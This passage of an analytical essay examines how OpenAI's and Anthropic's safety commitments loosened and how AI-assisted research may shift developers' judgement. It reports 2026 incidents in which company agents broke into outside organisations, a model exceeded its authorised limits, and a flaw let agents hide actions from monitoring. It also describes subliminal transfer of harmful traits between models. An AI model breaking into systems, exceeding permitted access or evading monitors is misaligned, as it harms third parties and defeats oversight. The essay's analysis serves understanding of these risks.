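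In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made it its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It worried that developers would race to build AGI without time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise left OpenAI free to race until then, and the Charter said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have enough influence.

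In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, with a cap on how much investors could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later named the cap and the Charter clause as two protections against bad incentives. The company wrote that without a cap it might be tempted to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

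OpenAI has also stopped repeating its promise to step aside for a safer project. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles for the company, and that promise is not among them. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not say what would trigger this or who would decide. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he never mentioned the Charter, so OpenAI has not explicitly withdrawn the clause.

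OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence of a change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The 2024 version, quoted in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But OpenAI had described its mission in almost the same words in 2018, and dealt with safety separately. The cap and the promise to step aside matter more, because they could have forced the company to give something up.

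### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic at first tried not to speed up the field. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used the model for safety research, and released it only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the protections each level required. Anthropic would test models for dangerous abilities during training. If a model approached the next level before that level's protections were ready, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

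Anthropic also anticipated the pressures of success. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. But it allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the old and new conditions at both companies.

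| Question | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| May OpenAI's investors earn unlimited returns? | No, there is a cap (2019) | Yes (2025) |
| What if a safer project is close to AGI? | OpenAI stops competing and helps it (2018) | OpenAI expects to work with others at times (2026) |
| What if Anthropic's safeguards are not ready? | It pauses (2023) | It delays if it has a "significant lead", or if all its competitors have strong safety measures (2026) |
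| Do rivals' risks excuse Anthropic's? | No (2023) | They can form part of its case for going ahead (2026) |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, the situation it expects.

The last row of the table shows the clearest reversal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would create a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if no rival had a similar model, but would add only 0.2 percentage points to the risk if rivals already sold similar ones. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to judge the model by the 2 per cent figure. It can now cite the 0.2-point increase as part of its justification, although it must say publicly that the overall risk is high and get approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee the company. If every developer reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total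 risk stays high.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy:

1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
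3. No company might be able to meet the requirements for more advanced models alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic's main argument was about collective action. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

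### Money, computers and rivals

Anthropic planned in 2023 to keep selling its existing models during any pause, so its revenue would not stop at once. But customers might leave for a rival's newer model. A company risks losing more revenue this way as it gains customers and as its rivals catch up.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, cited in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Figures for 2026 are less certain. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August. Axios, citing unnamed sources and without confirmation from OpenAI, reported nearly $70 billion in September. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion at the end of July.

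OpenAI has also promised to spend far more than it earns. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that it had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times its annualised revenue at the time. In his 2026 principles he defended such purchases as a way to make AI cheap and widely available. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* takes a more sceptical view. A company with bills this large needs its next model to sell, whatever its motive for the spending.

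OpenAI helped create its own competition when ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Google then hurried out its own chatbot, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By October 2025, OpenAI's managers were citing pressure from rivals in their "Code Orange" message. Each company could then point to the others as a reason not to slow down.

The best evidence that these pressures affected a pledge comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that declaring a model above the next danger threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think staff had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

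His account shows how a pledge can distort the evidence that is supposed to trigger it. Anthropic could have addressed this by giving the decision to outside evaluators, who would lose nothing if it paused. Version 3.0 takes a small step in that direction by requiring outside review in some circumstances, but the reviewers can only comment. Anthropic made a larger change by removing most of the consequences of an unwelcome finding.

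Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion in the same month as version 3.0, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site that relayed the news. The site adds that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, denied that the new policy was a capitulation. The investment cannot have started the push for the new policy, because Karnofsky had begun it a year earlier, in February 2025. He had joined Anthropic full-time only the month before, so new staff may have influenced the change as well as money.

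### Pauses after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed these changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that the company's unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. According to Axios, the pause covered two weeks of training that prepares models for release.

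Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, to review what had happened.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI tightened its security and set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. Separately, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide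 hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This probably cost OpenAI more than an 11-day pause, although it could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

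These decisions are good evidence that a product's side effects can make its designers more cautious. The harm had happened, outsiders knew about it, and the companies acted within weeks. But neither company wanted its agents to break into other people's computers, so they were mostly fixing a mistake. The pauses were also short, whereas Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's security requirements on the timescale Anthropic expected could have meant pausing for years. A company willing to pause for two weeks to fix its own security may not be willing to pause for two years while a rival overtakes it.

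A public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" went further than repairs and called for government help in building a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Fortune reports that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a result of the letter. One popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success but asked companies to slow down before losing control of anything next time.

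In September Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company committed to slowing down alone. Anthropic's position had therefore changed less since February than the essay's title suggests, because version 3.0 already rested on the claim that developers need to act together. DuPont had likewise preferred rules that bound its competitors. A leading company also has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down together, since it would keep its lead.

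### Learning, loose promises or rivalry

Anthropic explains the change as a result of learning from experience. The old policy had real successes, pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it turned on the stricter protections as a precaution, without proof that its models were dangerous. Karnofsky also argues that impossible requirements drew staff away from more useful safety work.

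But only one of the three official reasons, the difficulty of testing, is a discovery about AI models, and it doesn't clearly favour a looser rule. Anthropic designed the tests in its 2023 policy to give a warning before a model became dangerous, because it already knew that dangerous abilities were hard to measure. If the tests are even less reliable than it expected, that could equally justify a wider safety margin. The other two reasons are about what governments and competitors would do. Anthropic had foreseen careless competitors in 2023 and had refused to treat them as an excuse.

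Perhaps the pledges were never binding. Anthropic's board could always amend the policy, and Karnofsky says the text always allowed for dropping key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a generous reading of the first version, which gave only the example of an emergency like the rogue state. A revision in October 2024 added broader wording about rivals. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In 2023 the company called its most immediate commitments "difficult, binding constraints", and its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

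Karnofsky's own evidence also counts against this explanation. Staff would have had little reason to worry about declaring a model dangerous if they had thought the company could ignore the consequences. The pledge seems to have been binding enough to make them uncomfortable, though nobody knows whether the company would have kept it through the first expensive pause. OpenAI's looser promise to step aside left the details to future agreements, and there is no public sign that it ever affected a decision.

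Competition would probably have arrived without ChatGPT or Claude. Google already had strong AI researchers and unreleased chatbots, and OpenAI took its first step away from its non-profit model in 2019, before it had a successful product. The cost of computing explains that step better than customer feedback does. ChatGPT probably made the race start sooner and gave companies more to gain or lose, but nobody can say by how much. Other companies had done much to start the race Anthropic faced, so its policy change is only partly a response to its own products.

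The endorsement test has mixed results for both companies. Altman, one of OpenAI's two original co-chairs, led the restructuring, while the other, Elon Musk, sued to stop it. Anthropic's 2023 policy had rejected the argument that later prevailed. However, METR's original advice on such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023, allowed a company to keep going if careless rivals would not stop. The company first had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, and then admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 is closer to that advice than Anthropic's first policy was, but it does not require the company to exhaust the alternatives first.

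It is easier to show that the companies' incentives changed than that their goals did. Both companies may care about safety as much as they did at the start, but find their early promises much harder to keep.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish between the explanations. Anthropic's financial plans from 2023 onward would show whether it ever prepared to afford a pause, for example by negotiating computing contracts it could suspend. If it never did, its leaders probably did not expect to keep the promise. Early drafts of version 3.0 would show whether the first arguments were about unreliable tests or losing customers. Records of any OpenAI discussions of the Charter clause at times when a rival seemed to be ahead would also be useful.

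Future decisions could reveal more than old documents. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May 2026, according to the list on its website. A company that was changing its rules only because it was learning would tighten them at least sometimes when the evidence supported it, even when tightening was expensive. Anthropic has also promised to delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. If that happens, it will have to either keep the promise or decide that its lead is not significant after all.

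## AI that helps build AI: the tool changes its makers' judgement

ChatGPT's users influenced OpenAI from outside, through ratings and complaints, but an AI model directly affects the engineers who use it to build the next one. Working with the model may distort their judgement of what it can do and weaken their skills, and the model may pass hidden traits to its successor.

### How much of the work AI does

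Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's code. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson's estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. By May, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have also given estimates of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

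The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. He notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second human did.

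In September Anthropic published an index meant to measure who directs the work of building its AI, which a count of lines of code doesn't show. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI working without people). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and worked at level 3 or above in more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached level 5. Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, because Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

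OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

None of this shows how much faster the models are improving. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible.

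METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI caused 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 2, it alone would have brought the pace to about 1.8. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's narrow claim that AI had not yet doubled its progress, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

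METR still thought the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

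Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The estimate may also be too high, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check and compares recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow.

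### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but METR (2025) found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

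For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, a developer with average results would have expected to take 76 minutes with AI. The task would actually have taken 119 minutes, but afterwards the developer would have thought it took 80, so doing the work barely corrected the mistaken forecast.

The result about speed applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code very well, and it is now out of date. METR (2026) has since reported data from a larger trial that began in August 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

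Developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted this second trial. Some would not join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial likely understated AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial could not reliably measure by how much.

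The reluctance is understandable, since few people want to do by hand what a machine can do faster. But a fair test of a tool needs people who are willing to work without it, and they are becoming harder to find. Companies therefore rely more on staff's own estimates of how much the tool helps, which the first trial showed to be unreliable.

Estimates from 2026 vary enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Date | Estimate |
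|---|---|---|
| METR survey of 349 technical workers | February–April 2026 | 3 times the speed; 1.4–2 times the value |
| Poll of 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | About 4 times the output |
| Informal Slack polls at Anthropic | October 2026 | About 12 times the productivity |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, from all causes |

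Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat lower than its staff's estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, the estimate would require AI to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered that very unlikely. METR (2026) also had reasons to doubt the size of the answers in its own survey, and it treated the October polls as very weak evidence.

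Part of the gap between the staff's figures and the benchmark scores may not be a mistake. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster. The researcher now needs 0.5 + (0.5 ÷ 12) = 0.54 of the original time, so the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into this limit in practice, because its engineers cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

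Staff impressions matter because Anthropic has used them to decide whether a model is dangerous. By February 2026, its Opus 4.6 model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests of how well it could work alone. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic concluded from their answers that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

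A mistaken impression could therefore affect which safeguards a company thinks it needs, but the direction is hard to predict. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and employees who did the same would be too quick to declare a model powerful. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic pushed staff to declare that models were not powerful. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Either would distort the company's beliefs about its models without necessarily changing its goals.

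### Models that suggest what to do next

Claude could influence Anthropic's goals more directly if researchers let it choose what to work on. To test how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation, Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

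The researchers had done badly in these cases. In another 127 cases, where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude seems useful to a researcher who is stuck, but not yet a better guide in general. The judge may also favour the kinds of suggestions Claude makes.

The test also covered small decisions, such as how to find out why a training run kept crashing, rather than larger ones, such as what kind of model to build. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. No public record shows how often researchers follow Claude's suggestions, or whether those suggestions have shifted the company's research toward problems Claude handles well. Such a shift would be a small version of Winner's reverse adaptation.

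### Learning less while AI does the work

People who supervise AI-written code need to understand it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone completed coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz without AI. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the coding tasks.

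The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the group without it scored 67 per cent. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults). Participants without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to solve them alone.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored well, while those who let it write or debug most of the code scored badly. These groups were small. People also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

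The programmers were learning an unfamiliar tool and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether experienced AI researchers lose skills they already have. Some comments from Anthropic's staff suggest that they at least have less contact with the details. One had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic selected both comments for publication, so they don't show how common the experience is.

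Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked each action before an agent carried it out. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people. This arrangement is sensible because reading every flagged transcript would be impractical, but what Anthropic's staff notice now depends heavily on which cases the software selects.

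Engineers with weaker skills would mainly leave more errors in the product. They may want a safe model as much as ever, even if they can no longer debug one. The goal itself could change if a team could no longer check a requirement and replaced it with one that was easier to check, as schools did when they taught toward multiple-choice tests. Shen and Tamkin did not test for this, and no AI company has reported it happening.

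### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that this text can carry traits that a reader would never find in it. Their simplest experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls.
2. They had it write lists of numbers, and threw away any answer that contained anything else.
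3. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same original model, on the numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. The researchers got a more worrying result with a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but this teacher's student still gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

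The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, meaning the trained networks from which developers make particular versions. A simplified form of the researchers' proof shows why this matters. A model consists of a long list of numerical settings. Let Δ be the small change in those settings that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* describe how the model's answers about numbers respond to small changes in the settings. The teacher's answers then differ from the original model's by *J*Δ. Training the student to copy those answers moves its settings in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

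Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

which is a square and so never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher's settings or leaves it where it was, but cannot move it away. If the two models started from different settings, *J* is different for each and the argument breaks down. The proof covers only one small step of training, so it does not predict how strongly a trait will pass over a whole training run.

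A company that made several versions from one base model could pass a fault between them even after carefully checking the training text. Training a new base model for each generation should largely prevent this. The experiments changed what a model did but not what its builders wanted, so an inherited fault is an error, though an unusually hard one to see.

Traits passing between models could contribute to target drift if models also helped to define success. Anthropic already uses Claude to judge whether programming sessions succeeded and to review code. If a judge shares a trait with the model it assesses, it may not count that as a fault, and the company's measurements would gradually favour the trait. People who relied on those measurements might then ask for more of it. Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models under controlled conditions, but the rest of this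 sequence is conjecture.

### AI that helps hold a target in place

AI can also catch problems that people miss. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website and estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release.

AI agents have also done safety research. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, they studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score from training on correct answers each approach could close. If those scores were 60 and 80, for instance, an approach that scored 65 would close a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people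 chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Besides reducing error, this kind of work could give companies less reason to abandon their standards. Companies are tempted to lower a standard when meeting it demands too much, as Facebook did when repairs to its ranking threatened engagement, and AI could make repairs easier. There is also slight evidence that AI-run research may lean toward safety. In one week in July, safety work received about 12 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI-driven research, compared with about 6 per cent for its AI research as a whole.

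However, somebody must decide how a model should behave before anyone can call its behaviour an alignment failure. If a company came to want a more flattering chatbot, the same automated researchers could help build it. To act as an anchor, an AI system would have to compare the company's present goals with its original ones and be able to object. Even then, the company would control the system's instructions and whether anyone listened to its objections. METR's review of Anthropic is closer to an anchor because METR is independent, though it cannot make Anthropic change anything.

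### A short route and no documented change of goal

On the five-question test, this technology affects its designers more directly than those in the other five cases, because its designers also use it. Its original purpose is also fairly clear. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted advanced AI to be safe and beneficial, and they built coding agents to help people write software.

Misjudged benefits, weaker skills and hidden traits count as unintended effects, but the faster pace does not, since OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher. The experiments show that each of these three effects can happen, though mostly in settings very different from the meetings where companies decide what to build.

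The case fails at the fourth question. No public record identifies a dated decision in which an AI company wanted something different from its next model because working with the previous one had distorted its judgement. The February 2026 finding on Opus 4.6 comes nearest, because it depended on what 16 Claude users thought of the model. But nobody has shown that using Claude changed their answers, and the finding concerned risk rather than what Anthropic was trying to build. Companies have given AI more of the work, but usefulness, cost and competition can easily explain that.

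The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders see little of how these companies set goals, and in November Anthropic withheld most of the evidence about what was driving its progress. METR's method could be adapted to test whether using AI changes the goals a company sets. A company could ask several teams to write objectives for its next model, randomly choose which teams may use AI, and have outsiders who don't know which teams those were compare the results with the company's founding commitments. The experiment would have to happen while some teams are still willing to do the job without AI.

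## What the cases share, and when removing errors is not enough

The table compares the six cases on the five questions. It also shows which way side effects pushed the designer's target, and how strong the evidence is that they did.

| Case | Original purpose | Unintended effect | Route to the designer | Later choice | Other explanations | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
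| Space Shuttle | Cheap, routine flights that brought crews home | Safe returns made damage look harmless | Inspections, reviews, launch bookings | NASA accepted O-ring erosion (March 1984) | Cost; managers who overruled engineers | Away from the purpose | Strong for beliefs |
| CFCs | Refrigerants that did not poison people | Ozone loss | Outside science, threat of regulation | DuPont backed limits (1986), then a phase-out (1988) | Profit from substitutes | Toward the purpose | Strong |
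| News Feed | Better time with friends, or more comments | Publishers and parties posted angrier material | Surveys, complaints, internal research | Zuckerberg refused wider repairs that would cost MSI (April 2020) | Engagement was always the goal | Away, if the public purpose was sincere | Moderate |
| ChatGPT | AI that benefits people | Users grew attached to one model | Ratings, emails, usage figures | OpenAI restored GPT-4o (August 2025) and made later models warmer | Ordinary customer service; competition | Mixed | Strong for incentives, weak for goals |
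| Safety pledges | Safety ahead of profit and rivalry | Commercial success made pausing more costly | Revenue, rivals, pressure on staff who judged models | Anthropic replaced its promise to pause (February 2026) | Learning; rivals who would have come anyway | Mostly away | Moderate |
| AI research | Safe, useful AI | Misjudged benefits, weaker skills, hidden traits | Staff use the tool themselves | None on record | Usefulness, cost, competition | Unknown | Weak |

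The five cases with a dated decision offer stronger evidence that the designer's beliefs or incentives changed than that its goals did. A change in beliefs or incentives is still enough for target drift, because a manager who cares about users but has to protect a score will build much the same feed as one who cares only about the score.

The six cases can't show how common drift is, since each attracted attention because something had gone wrong or seemed likely to. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare *Challenger* with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. AI companies, they argue, are under similar pressures and could complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. But they chose accidents with unusually full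 records, and they accept that such cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

### Harm that looks like success

Designers do not seem to respond most readily when harm falls on people close to them. NASA managers loosened the standard for the Shuttle even though the agency's own crews bore the risk. DuPont eventually gave up CFCs, which spread a small risk across everyone on Earth.

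Early signs of harm did not guarantee a response either. Inspectors found O-ring damage after the second Shuttle flight, more than four years before the accident. Facebook was hearing complaints about its new ranking within a year. Ozone loss took decades to build up, yet it led to the most complete change of course of the six cases.

How a side effect looked on the designer's existing measures seems to matter more. A Shuttle that landed with a damaged ring counted as a successful flight. An argument between strangers raised Facebook's score, and a person who couldn't cope without ChatGPT raised the rate at which users returned. Ozone loss, by contrast, never looked like success to DuPont. The flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update looked like success in trials, but public ridicule soon exposed it. Dependence was harder to notice because it showed up in the same figures as satisfaction.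 With so few cases, this is only a hypothesis, but one could test it on other products.

Competition also differed between the cases. Only the CFC manufacturers came under rules that also bound most of their rivals. Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic could each expect to lose business to a competitor that did not make the same sacrifice. Competition probably makes drift worse, but drift can happen without it, because NASA's standard loosened while the Shuttle was the US government's main launcher.

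### A model of a moving target

An invented model can illustrate how a product moves away from its purpose while its measured error stays low, but nobody has fitted the model to data.

Let *x* be the system's distance from the original purpose, and *r* the target's distance from it. The gap between *x* and *r* is the error that the designer can measure. In each round of building and revising:

- *x* becomes *x* + *k*(*r* − *x*)
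- *r* becomes (1 − *a*)*r* + *gx*

Here *k* is the share of the error that the designer removes, so *k* = 1 means the designer removes all of it. The system's side effects pull on the target with strength *g*. The anchor's strength, *a*, is the share of the target's existing drift that the anchor undoes each round.

Suppose the sleep company begins with a crude app (*x* = 1) and the right target (*r* = 0). Its engineers remove half the error each round (*k* = 0.5), the side effects have a modest pull (*g* = 0.1), and there is no anchor (*a* = 0). In the first round, the app moves halfway to the target, to 0.5, while the side effects move the target to 0 + (0.1 × 1) = 0.1.

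| Round | App's distance from purpose (*x*) | Target's distance from purpose (*r*) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.338 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.656 | 0.768 | 0.112 |
| 26 | 1.072 | 1.256 | 0.183 |

By round 4 the measured error is zero, and about a fifth of that improvement came from the target moving toward the app. Management writers call a similar trap "drifting goals". The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* explains that lowering a goal closes the gap between goal and performance but also removes the pressure to improve. The article adds that lowering a goal is sometimes wise, but that it is hard to tell a sensible adjustment from erosion.

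Drift then grows by about 8.5 per cent a round. In round 26 the app is further from its original purpose than the crude first version was. Yet the measured error is 82 per cent lower than at the start, so a manager who looked only at the error would think the project had gone well.

Better engineering delays the problem but does not solve it. With *k* = 1, each version exactly matches the previous round's target, and the app still passes a distance of 1 in about round 30. The app takes more rounds to get that far because it first moves closer to the purpose. Drift then grows slightly faster than before, at 9.2 per cent a round, because an app that follows a moving target more closely also produces more of the side effects that move it.

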